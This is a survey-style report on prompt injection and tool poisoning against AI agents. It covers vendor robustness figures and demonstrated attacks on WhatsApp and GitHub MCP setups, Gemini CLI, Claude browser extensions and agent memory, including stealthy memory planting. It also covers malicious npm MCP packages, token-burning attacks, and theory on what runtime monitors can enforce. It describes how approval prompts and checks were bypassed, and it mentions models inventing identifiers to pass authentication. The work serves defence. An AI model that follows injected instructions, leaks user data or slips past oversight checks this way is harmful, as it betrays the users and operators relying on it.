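OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of this kind. In the company's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13%, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The other test used 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

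VentureBeat published figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the agency Digital Applied (2026) published one figure from the June card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Average over attacks | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Average over attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
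| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | Average over attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | A success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | A success within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | A success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
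| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | A success within 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The number of attempts makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

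P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the 17.8% success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.6 would imply about 95% after 15 attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts weren't independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others however often the attacker tried. Nobody can therefore reliably convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for many, and readers need to know which one a system card reports. An attacker who can send a thousand emails gets many attempts, so a check may have to stop more than one of them.

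The choice of attacks affects the results at least as much. In OpenAI's own test, 3.77% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In another evaluation in the Astra card, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that scenario to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% is a poor guide to ordinary browsing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly points out that the 3.77% is a share of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

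OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, exposing the model to automated attacks and rewarding resistance, so OpenAI's own test may resemble the training. The Gray Swan result is a useful check because the attacks came from another organisation. The attack success rate fell by about two thirds in the Gray Swan test, compared with about 94% in OpenAI's.

These large gains against malicious content don't necessarily extend to tool descriptions. In MSB, GPT-5 resisted two kinds of malicious tool result almost completely but still followed nearly half of the poisoned descriptions. A developer who connects an agent to unfamiliar MCP servers needs to test it against poisoned tool metadata, even if it scores well on malicious web pages and emails.

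### Capability and vulnerability

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, and attributed this to the models' greater skill at following instructions. The best evidence for this in MCPTox comes from testing the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, by 22 to 35 percentage points.

The evidence on size is weaker.

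| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The 14b model was less vulnerable than the 8b, and the 235b less than the 32b. The 235b model uses only about 22 billion parameters at a time, which may explain the second exception but not the first. Comparisons between developers don't support a simple trend either. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was about twice as vulnerable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model.

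MSB supports the claim more strongly. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks (86.37%) and also had the highest attack success rate (60.94%). Across all ten models, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.8, based on the published averages. Part of this follows from the design of the test, because the attacker's goal also requires tool calls, so a model that can't edit files will fail both user tasks and attacks that depend on editing one. GPT-5 was an exception. It completed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 but had a below-average attack success rate.

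Zong and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, also found a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and every model they tested was vulnerable to some attacks.

Among later models, the more capable ones were not always more vulnerable. In the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model, Sol, still did worst, but by less than a percentage point. TechRepublic gives average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In the next generation, the order reversed. Attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called its most capable widely released model at the time, and 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol.

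Anthropic's newer models also improved against injection. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, although it performed about as well as earlier models against malicious attacks overall. In coding, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to injection than Sonnet 4.6.

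The most likely interpretation is that skill with tools makes an attack possible and training strongly affects how often it works. MCPTox recorded the effect of skill in models that rarely refused, which suggests they had little training against poisoned descriptions. The 2026 results don't prove that greater capability itself protects a model, because developers added new robustness training at the same time.

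New releases do not always improve on earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get forbidden help, and changed when the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks differ from injection through tools, but the decline is a reason to repeat the tests on each new model before relaxing the rules around it.

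## Cases and measurements from deployed systems

Three kinds of report provide evidence on how often deployed agents encounter malicious instructions and how much harm the attacks do. In a demonstration, researchers attack a live product, usually with their own accounts, and show that the attack can work. In a case of confirmed malicious use, somebody finds code or text that a real attacker released. A count gives the number of items in a scan or a stream of traffic that matched some definition of an attack.

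Press coverage often conflates specific attacks with prompt injection in general. For example, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says that a demonstration from April 2025 "has become an industry". Its first evidence is a count of detections by the security company Check Point, but that count covers prompt injection in general, not the attack in the demonstration.

### WhatsApp and GitHub, spring 2025

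Six days after publishing the first notice on tool poisoning, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer tried the attack on a WhatsApp account. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), they connected Cursor to a trusted server that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that they controlled. The second server's fact-of-the-day tool had a harmless description when the user approved it, but the server switched to a malicious one the next time it started. When the agent later sent a WhatsApp message for the user, it addressed the message to the attacker's number and included the user's chats.

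The attack combined a rug pull with shadowing, so the fact tool never had to run, and neither WhatsApp's encryption nor a sandbox around the malicious server would have helped. Invariant Labs described the leak as the entire chat history, but noted that the history had to be in the model's context already. The agent passed on what an earlier request for the list of chats had returned, which could be far less than everything the user had written.

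A second experiment, added two days later, needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent read it while listing chats and then leaked the user's contacts. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer found this attack harder, and the text from their first experiment didn't work unchanged. They suspected that models give less authority to tool output than to tool descriptions. MSB later measured that pattern in GPT-5 and the opposite in GPT-4o-mini.

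Both attacks were experiments, and Invariant Labs reported no victims. It advised users to be careful about connecting agents to untrusted servers. That advice doesn't help against the second attack, because anyone with the user's number can send a message.

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner demonstrated an attack on GitHub, the site where developers store and share code. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes their demonstration account, which had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. They placed the attack in an issue, a kind of bug report that anyone can file on a public repository. When they asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues, the agent read the malicious one, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public game. The exposed data included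 the names of private projects and the account holder's salary and plan to move to South America.

This attack used only genuine tools with unaltered descriptions. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching its MCP server. GitHub has since narrowed the problem in several ways. In August 2025, for example, it began inspecting tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain exposed secrets, such as access keys (GitHub, 2025). That rule addresses a common kind of theft, but it would probably have missed the salary in the demonstration, which doesn't look like an access key.

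In December, GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" that restricts content from untrusted contributors to public repositories, and began cleaning incoming content by default. Lockdown mode filters what the agent reads, so it doesn't need to recognise what the agent might leak. It also withholds genuine bug reports written by strangers, which a maintainer may want the agent to read. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*, a bug in the mode meant that when several people shared one server, the lockdown checks for all of them ran with the first person's credentials.

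The same entry point also worked against an agent running unattended. SmarterArticles reports that in December 2025 Rein Daelman of Aikido Security filed an issue containing hidden instructions in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. An agent in the repository's automated pipeline then ran commands that leaked access keys for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. Google patched the flaw within four days.

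### Browsers and memory, summer 2026

In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) grouped four pieces of research from a period of about ten days under one headline about broken agents. Only two demonstrated an attack on an agent. A third, from the company Semgrep, concerned a poisoned open-weight model, where the fault is in the model itself. The fourth counted changes to connectors, the add-ons that link an assistant to other services, and involved no attack.

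The first demonstration was on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. The user can click to start any of nine built-in tasks. Manifold Security found that the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one. Constantin wrote that any installed extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the other extension must already be able to run a script on the claude.ai website. Forged clicks could start tasks that read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments.

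Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May and received an acknowledgment the next day, according to TechRadar. Version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, still had it. By then, Anthropic had partly fixed an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, by limiting outside callers to a fixed list of permitted tasks. This stopped other extensions from giving Claude arbitrary instructions, but they could still start any task on the list because it doesn't restrict who can start them. The attack resembles a direct injection because the forged request appears to come from the user, and the request contains no malicious text for a filter to find.

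The second demonstration concerned an agent's long-term memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a paper from the same month, describes an attack of this type that needs only one email. The agent reads the email during a routine task, such as checking the inbox, and saves a false memory. When the user later asks about something related, the false memory changes the answer. The attack counts as fully successful if the agent's stored state contains the intended memory, its reply during the routine task doesn't reveal that anything was saved, and the later answer changes.

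Greshake and colleagues showed the same two phases in 2023. The newer attack also trains the model that writes the emails. That model is rewarded both for planting the memory and for keeping the agent from mentioning it, across agent set-ups that the attacker can't see in advance. A user who reads only the agent's replies would therefore have little chance of noticing the attack.

In August, researchers from Zenity presented a group of attacks called PleaseFix at the security conference Black Hat. Notebookcheck describes live demonstrations on several AI browsers. With Claude in Chrome, the attack needed only a prepared email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox. The agent sent out the contents of the user's Gmail and shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without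 User Approval* reports that Zenity had told the affected companies about individual flaws, and that its research did not confirm widespread use by criminals.

### Confirmed malicious use

The best-documented malicious MCP server is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It copied the name and code of a genuine server from Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an address controlled by the package's developer. Koi, the security company that found the package, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, independently records that the package stole email data from that version onward.

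Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package and that its own service was unaffected. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. Deletion doesn't remove copies already installed, so Koi and Postmark both told users to uninstall it and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The number of people who lost data is much less certain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and arrived at about 300 organisations. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected organisation. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, but that count includes the harmless versions, and one organisation can download a package many times.

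The developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to The Hacker News. By those dates, the clean period lasted two days. Koi nevertheless presents the case as a tool that won its users' trust over 15 clean versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Users probably trusted the package more for Postmark's name than for a record of good service.

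The harmful line in this theft was in the tool's code, so the theft was not tool poisoning. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a second package, *mcp-server-postgres*, which imitated the official server for the Postgres database and sent out information such as the computer's name as soon as someone installed it. This was even further from an attack on the model, because it could happen on a computer where no agent ever ran.

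There is also evidence that people outside research use malicious text. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were increasingly using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to plant self-promotional text in the memories of AI assistants and influence their later recommendations. A user who follows a biased recommendation might lose money, but would have trouble tracing the loss to a button they clicked weeks earlier.

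Criminals have also shown interest in indirect prompt injection. Check Point Research (2026) noted in a May bulletin that researchers had identified phishing campaigns that use it. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it. Both reports are evidence of attempts, but a phishing campaign or a tool under development does not establish that an agent followed the instructions.

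### Microsoft's report on poisoned descriptions

A June post by Microsoft (2026) is harder to classify. Microsoft's incident response team describes an attack on a company's finance department, where an agent helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can access a list of approved suppliers, email, and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The person responsible for the service approved the outside server without a separate security review.

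A developer then changes the description of the server's tool but not its name or the summary shown to users. The new description directs the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next request. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends the invoice data with its request. The server passes the data to the attacker and returns a plausible answer, so the analyst sees nothing unusual.

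Microsoft presents the finance story as an illustration of an attack pattern, so it shouldn't be cited as a breach. Microsoft also states that such techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but says it doesn't disclose details of any affected organisation. The post doesn't give the number of attacks, their dates or any losses. It is therefore some evidence that attackers have used poisoned descriptions against real companies, but outsiders can't check it as they can check the code of postmark-mcp.

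Microsoft recommends reviewing every change to a tool's description as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions, enabling only the tools an agent needs, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. Several of its other recommended fixes are products that Microsoft sells.

### The checks that were already in place

Most of these systems had an approval prompt or a rule of some kind.

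| Case | Check in place | Why the attack could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The user confirms each call | The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the start of the message |
| GitHub | Claude Desktop asks before each call by default | Many users choose to allow every call |
| Claude for Chrome, July | Fixed list of tasks, and an approval box by default | The list ignores who starts a task, and users can turn the box off |
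| Claude in Chrome, August | A mode that asks before acting | The demonstration worked in that mode |
| postmark-mcp | Any rule on the agent's calls | The tool added the extra recipient after the call |
| Microsoft's finance scenario | Approved server, and the analyst's own permissions | Each action was within what the company allowed |

The row for postmark-mcp is hypothetical because none of the reports describes the rules its users had. In the other cases, approval failed in different ways. In the WhatsApp attack, Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog left out the information the user needed. A better dialog would have helped, although SmarterArticles wrote that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant. Better dialogs would not help a GitHub user who had switched confirmations off.

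The August demonstration is the most worrying evidence about approval prompts because the user had chosen the cautious mode. PointGuard AI describes the result more mildly, writing that prompts did not reliably stop every chain of actions, so they may have stopped some.

Coding agents often have a list of commands they may run without approval. In October 2025, Will Vandevanter of Trail of Bits showed that some agents checked a command's name but not its arguments, so a permitted command could start a program not on the list. SmarterArticles, which describes this work, also reports a flaw in Claude Code that let malicious content inside a permitted command bypass the approval prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.20.

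After the GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs proposed a rule that compares calls with each other. It limits the agent to one repository per session. In symbols, the software blocks call aⱼ if the session contains an earlier call aᵢ with

repo(aᵢ) ≠ repo(aⱼ)

where repo(a) is the repository named in the call, including its owner. This would have stopped the agent at its first attempt to read a private repository, because it had already read the public one. It needs no judgment about whether an issue is malicious or whether a salary is private. It also blocks anyone who wants to copy a fix from one project to another. And it wouldn't have caught the leak from Google's repository, where the agent found the keys without visiting a second one. Invariant Labs sold the software in which it wrote this rule, but a developer could write the same comparison in any system that records earlier calls.

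Microsoft's scenario calls for a different test, because the server, the user and the tool were all approved. The only visible sign of the attack was the content of one argument, which held a summary of 30 invoices in a request about one supplier. Microsoft suggests inspecting arguments for sensitive data and raising an alert when they are larger than usual. To write such a rule in advance, a developer has to know which data is sensitive or how much data a normal request contains.

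### Stolen money and inflated bills

None of the cases above includes a confirmed theft of money. They mostly involve agents that handle email, code and documents, so they are poor evidence of how often agents that make payments or hold cryptocurrency lose money. Microsoft's finance scenario comes closest to payment fraud. In it, the attacker obtains details of unpaid invoices, which someone could then use to send a convincing false bill, but the scenario does not include that further crime.

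An attacker can also cost a victim money by making an agent do unnecessary work. Companies usually pay for a language model by the token, so a longer run costs more. The most widely reported figure, a 658-fold increase in cost, comes from an experiment in *Beyond Max Tokens*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from Nanyang Technological University and three other universities.

Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool server changes only the text that the agent reads. The text leads the agent to make more calls and reason at greater length, but the tool's inputs remain valid and the agent's final answer remains correct. The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search to find the changes that raised the cost most while the task still succeeded. They tested six language models on standard sets of tool-use tasks.

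Some runs exceeded 60,000 tokens. The attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times. It also filled 35% to 74% of the key-value cache, the graphics processor memory that holds the text a model is working on. Filling this cache slows the service for other users of the same hardware.

The 658-fold increase is a maximum, and it may come from a query that normally uses few tokens. If the same query also produced the longest runs, it would normally have used only about 90 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a run of 60,000 tokens costs 60 cents, so an attacker would need roughly 1,700 such runs to cost the victim $1,000. A busy service could reach that number in a day, but a single user would probably notice the delay first.

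Each call in the chain can be harmless, so a rule that checks calls one at a time can miss the attack. The researchers found that prompt filters and monitors on final answers also seldom detected it, since neither checks the length of the chain between prompt and answer. A developer can still limit the damage with a simple rule, such as a cap on the number of calls or tokens per task. The cap works without detecting the attack, but it also stops the occasional legitimate task that needs a very long run.

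### What monitoring companies counted

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) states that detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. Check Point, which sells software that screens prompts for attacks, attributes the figures to its own product, Check Point AI Security.

SmarterArticles reported Check Point's figure as a fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection. Check Point measured the length of the malicious text, and it treats length as a sign of indirect injection because long text is more typical of attacks through documents and agents. Length is a reasonable but imperfect sign, since a user can also paste a long attack into a chat, and an attacker can hide a short instruction in an email. The figure is a share of prompts, not of agents or companies, and a detection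 doesn't mean that the model followed the instruction.

False alarms can have a large effect on such a figure. If q is the true share of malicious prompts, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake, then the share it reports is

d = r × q + f × (1 − q)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector screens a million prompts, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 90% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.9% of the rest, which produces 900 correct flags and 8,991 false alarms. The detector has flagged about 1% of all prompts, but only one flag in 11 is correct. If it still caught 90% of attacks but never raised a false alarm, the same number of flags would mean about 11,000 malicious prompts. Readers therefore can't convert a reported 1% into a rate of attacks without knowing what share of attacks the detector catches and what share of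 harmless prompts it flags.

A rise over time is somewhat more informative, because a steady rate of false alarms doesn't produce one. But the count could also have risen because Check Point's customers connected more agents to long documents in those months, new customers joined, or the company updated its detector. Customers also test their defences with attacks of their own, and a product that screens traffic can count those tests as attacks. A seller of security software benefits from a high count, so it has little reason to define an attack narrowly.

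Other growth figures have the same limits. Tech Times, citing OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, reports that prompt injection attempts rose by about 340% in a year, to about 4.4 times the previous level. Without the starting number, it is unclear whether attempts are now common or still rare.

Changes to an assistant's connectors can create opportunities for attack. For *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the security company PromptArmor tracked the connectors available in the two assistants for six weeks. It counted about 6,700 changes, an average of 160 a day, including new tools, wider permissions, new abilities to write data and new instructions for the model.

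PromptArmor counted changes of every kind, which would include ordinary software updates, so the figure doesn't measure how many connectors were malicious. It is relevant to whether approving a tool once is enough, and to how much work pinning would create. A company that used every connector and reviewed every change would have 160 reviews a day. Most companies use only a few connectors and would have far fewer reviews, but someone would still need to read new instructions before the agent did. PromptArmor offers to track these changes for customers, so it too benefits from a broad definition.

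### Attacks that nobody counts

All of these figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. If a monitoring product's detector misses an attack, the product records the prompt as harmless rather than unknown, which lowers the reported share of attacks. False alarms raise that share, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Some attack routes are much easier to notice than others. Koi could find the extra line in postmark-mcp because npm publishes the code of its packages. Outsiders can't inspect the code of a server that runs on the attacker's own computers. Invariant Labs pointed out that a server can limit a malicious description to a short period or to particular users, so a scanner that checks at another time or from another account would retrieve only the harmless version. In Microsoft's scenario, the analyst receives a correct-looking answer, and the default settings may raise no alert.

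Detection is only the first step towards a public case, because the victim or the investigator also has to disclose it. In simplified form,

C = A × s × u

where C is the number of public cases, A is the number of successful attacks, s is the share that somebody notices and u is the share of those that somebody makes public. If people notice 5% of attacks and disclose 20% of those, 1,000 attacks produce ten public cases. If they notice and disclose 90% at each step, 12 attacks produce about the same number. The public record can't distinguish between these two situations.

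A company can estimate s for its own systems by staging attacks and counting how many its staff or software notice. Liu and colleagues included a company red-team exercise in their work on TraceAegis. Such exercises cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

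## What theory says a rule set can catch

How many attacks a set of rules misses cannot be determined from the public record. But mathematical results establish which requirements a perfectly written check can and cannot enforce, so a developer can tell whether a missed attack calls for a better rule or for something other than a rule.

### Requirements that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors, software that checks each step a program is about to take and stops the program if the step would break a policy. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a requirement for which every violation occurs within a finite number of events and can't be undone by anything the program does afterwards. Formally, if a run x violates the requirement, then for some number n, every run that begins with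 the first n events of x also violates it.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows every step before the first read and every step except sending afterwards. If the program then tries to send a message, the violation is certain, and the monitor can stop the program before the message leaves.

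A requirement that every paying customer eventually receives a service is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long a customer has waited, the service may arrive at the next step. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the deadline is a number of program steps, the monitor can stop the program in time. If it is a number of seconds, the monitor can detect the breach but can't prevent it, because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later extended the theory to separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

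A monitor cannot enforce secrecy exactly, for a different reason. Whether a program reveals a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. Qu and colleagues' condition for an agent's judgment, that irrelevant text should not change its decision, also compares two runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Blocking every action would enforce every policy of this kind. A narrower rule, such as the one against sending after reading a file, prevents some leaks but also stops harmless programs that read one file and send an unrelated message.

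### Irreversible actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses *edit automata*, which can hold back a program's action and carry it out later. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, an edit automaton can hold each payment, let the program continue as if the payment had gone through, and release the money only once the confirmation arrives.

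This works only if the action can be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, let the program receive a reply, and then decide not to have sent it. Many of an agent's important calls can't be delayed this way because they involve a person or a computer outside the developer's control.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to agents whose calls are irreversible. A gate inspects each proposed call and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. The gate is *sound* if no sequence of proposals can produce a forbidden history, and *transparent* if it never blocks or changes a call in a sequence that obeys the policy. Ray proves that a gate can be both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories the policy permits. The theorem assumes that the gate's predicates are always correct.

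For one direction of the proof, a gate that can recognise permitted histories blocks any call that would lead out of them and allows everything else. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run whose every beginning could still continue into a run that obeys the policy. A transparent gate has to allow each call in turn until it has allowed the whole forbidden run, so it can't be sound.

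In the payment example, blocking the payment may disrupt a sequence in which the confirmation would have come, but if the gate allows the payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. Letting the gate replace calls doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce. A developer can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation first, since "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property.

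### Three policies for one assistant

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money, subject to three policies. It must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

For the daily cap, the gate keeps a running total s(k, w) for each recipient k and day w. It allows a transfer of amount v only if

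s(k, w) + v ≤ c

where c is the cap. If the cap is $500 and the agent has already sent Bob $450 today, the gate allows another $50 but blocks $51. A limit of $500 on each transfer, by contrast, would allow any number of $450 payments. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own could start a new day whenever it liked.

The revocation policy needs even less memory, just a single flag that changes when the user revokes access. The gate then blocks every attempt to send. If the records of payments and of the revocation are accurate, the gate enforces both policies without misses or false blocks.

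The policy on personal data combines an exact test with a judgment. Ordinary code can compare the recipient with the approved list. Whether the message contains personal data depends on the message's meaning, since a sentence can identify someone without a name or number. A judge, usually another language model, has to decide this and will sometimes be wrong. Ray's theorem would cover the policy if the judge never erred, so its guarantee doesn't extend to any judge a developer can use.

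*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many written requirements ordinary code can enforce. It examined policies for three agents, which handled customer service, voice commands in a car and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and all but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as testing a call's arguments. The 33 that code could not enforce mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One forbade offering compensation unless the user explicitly asked for it, which leaves open what counts as asking.

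The share ranged from 17 of 18 requirements for the car to 34 of 57 for medical records, where a language model had written the policy. All three agents have a limited set of tools, so the 74% is a poor guide to an agent that can browse the web and run any command. The figure also counts requirements and doesn't measure harm.

A developer can also prove that the checking software applies its rules correctly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this for rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events. The proof covers the step from the written rule to the decision on a call, but it doesn't show that the rules themselves are the right ones.

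Ray also studied whether software can examine the rules themselves, for example to check whether a rule set could ever block anything. If rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can answer this for every rule set. An algorithm does exist for rules like the daily cap, which keep totals that only rise and compare each total with a fixed limit.

### Judging a program before it runs

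An agent can also write a program and ask to run it, so a single tool call can run millions of steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether such a program may run. The gatekeeper can test the program for any length of time, but a machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves the following for three requirements.

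| Requirement | Can evidence prove every violation? | Can evidence prove every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the value of a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

It is easy to prove that a program performs a forbidden operation. The gatekeeper runs the program until it does, and the number of steps is the evidence. But no rulebook can clear every safe program. A program might search for the solution to a puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one, which makes it safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that cleared every safe program could therefore be used to prove, for every computation that never ends, that it never ends, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

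One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Showing that the program is safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

This theorem means that a gatekeeper who runs only programs proven safe will refuse some that would have done no harm. A runtime rule doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It stops the forbidden operation when the program attempts it, so it catches every violation of a prohibition. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that rules must miss forbidden actions, and Pérez-Acle treats runtime monitors as a separate case.

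The theorem is relevant to agents that can run scripts. A rule that reads the script before it starts has the gatekeeper's problem, while a sandbox can act as a monitor. A time limit on the script makes the gatekeeper's question answerable, but Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the program is allowed to.

Programs that become unsafe only after a test ends rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and test runs of 128 steps exposed every unsafe program that the analysis could identify. But an attacker who knows how long the test lasts can write such a program deliberately.

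Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) draw a similar boundary in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly if the policy lists the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each of them, but not if the violation is the delivery of a text and no algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Amer and colleagues stress that this result sets no minimum for the average error, and that an exact check exists in principle whenever outputs have a maximum length. Their theorem therefore doesn't prove that software must make mistakes about personal data in ordinary emails. The evidence for such mistakes comes from tests of actual judges.

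### Four sources of misses

Software that checks every call and that an attacker can't switch off will stop every event the rules forbid, provided the predicate recognises the event and the software can observe and stop it. If a harmful action still gets past such software, then either the rules didn't list the harm, the predicate was wrong, the software couldn't see a relevant fact, or the requirement wasn't a safety property.

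An unlisted harm is one that no rule forbids. Ray's daily cap applies to each recipient, so an agent that sends $500 to each of 20 accounts obeys it while losing $10,000. The gate enforced the policy correctly, so the policy's author would have to add a cap on the total to prevent the loss. Agent benchmarks are of limited help in finding such gaps. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 49 gave the agent no explicit policy.

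A rule can have all the information it needs and still fail because its predicate is wrong. Schneider warns that a rule against sending works only if its author has identified every way to send, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For an agent, loading an image can be a way to send. A language model that misses personal data in an email makes the same kind of error. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models have invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A predicate that tested only whether a call included an identifier would accept an invented one.

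A predicate can correctly evaluate everything it receives and still lack a fact it needs. In the postmark-mcp case, the missing fact was the recipient that the tool added after the call. In other cases, the fact is in a company's records, such as a customer's withdrawal of consent. The benchmark PhantomPolicy tests such cases. A more careful rule helps only if it also has access to the missing information.

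The last source is a requirement whose violation never becomes certain at any point in a run, or one that compares several possible runs. The gate can then enforce only a substitute, such as a deadline or a stricter prohibition, and harm that satisfies the substitute still gets through. For example, if a gate blocks only explicit instructions in a scientific paper, praise in the text can still sway the agent that reviews it.

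Later tests measure how large these gaps are in actual rule sets. The theory doesn't predict their size because it assumes a policy is already written.

### How misses accumulate over a task

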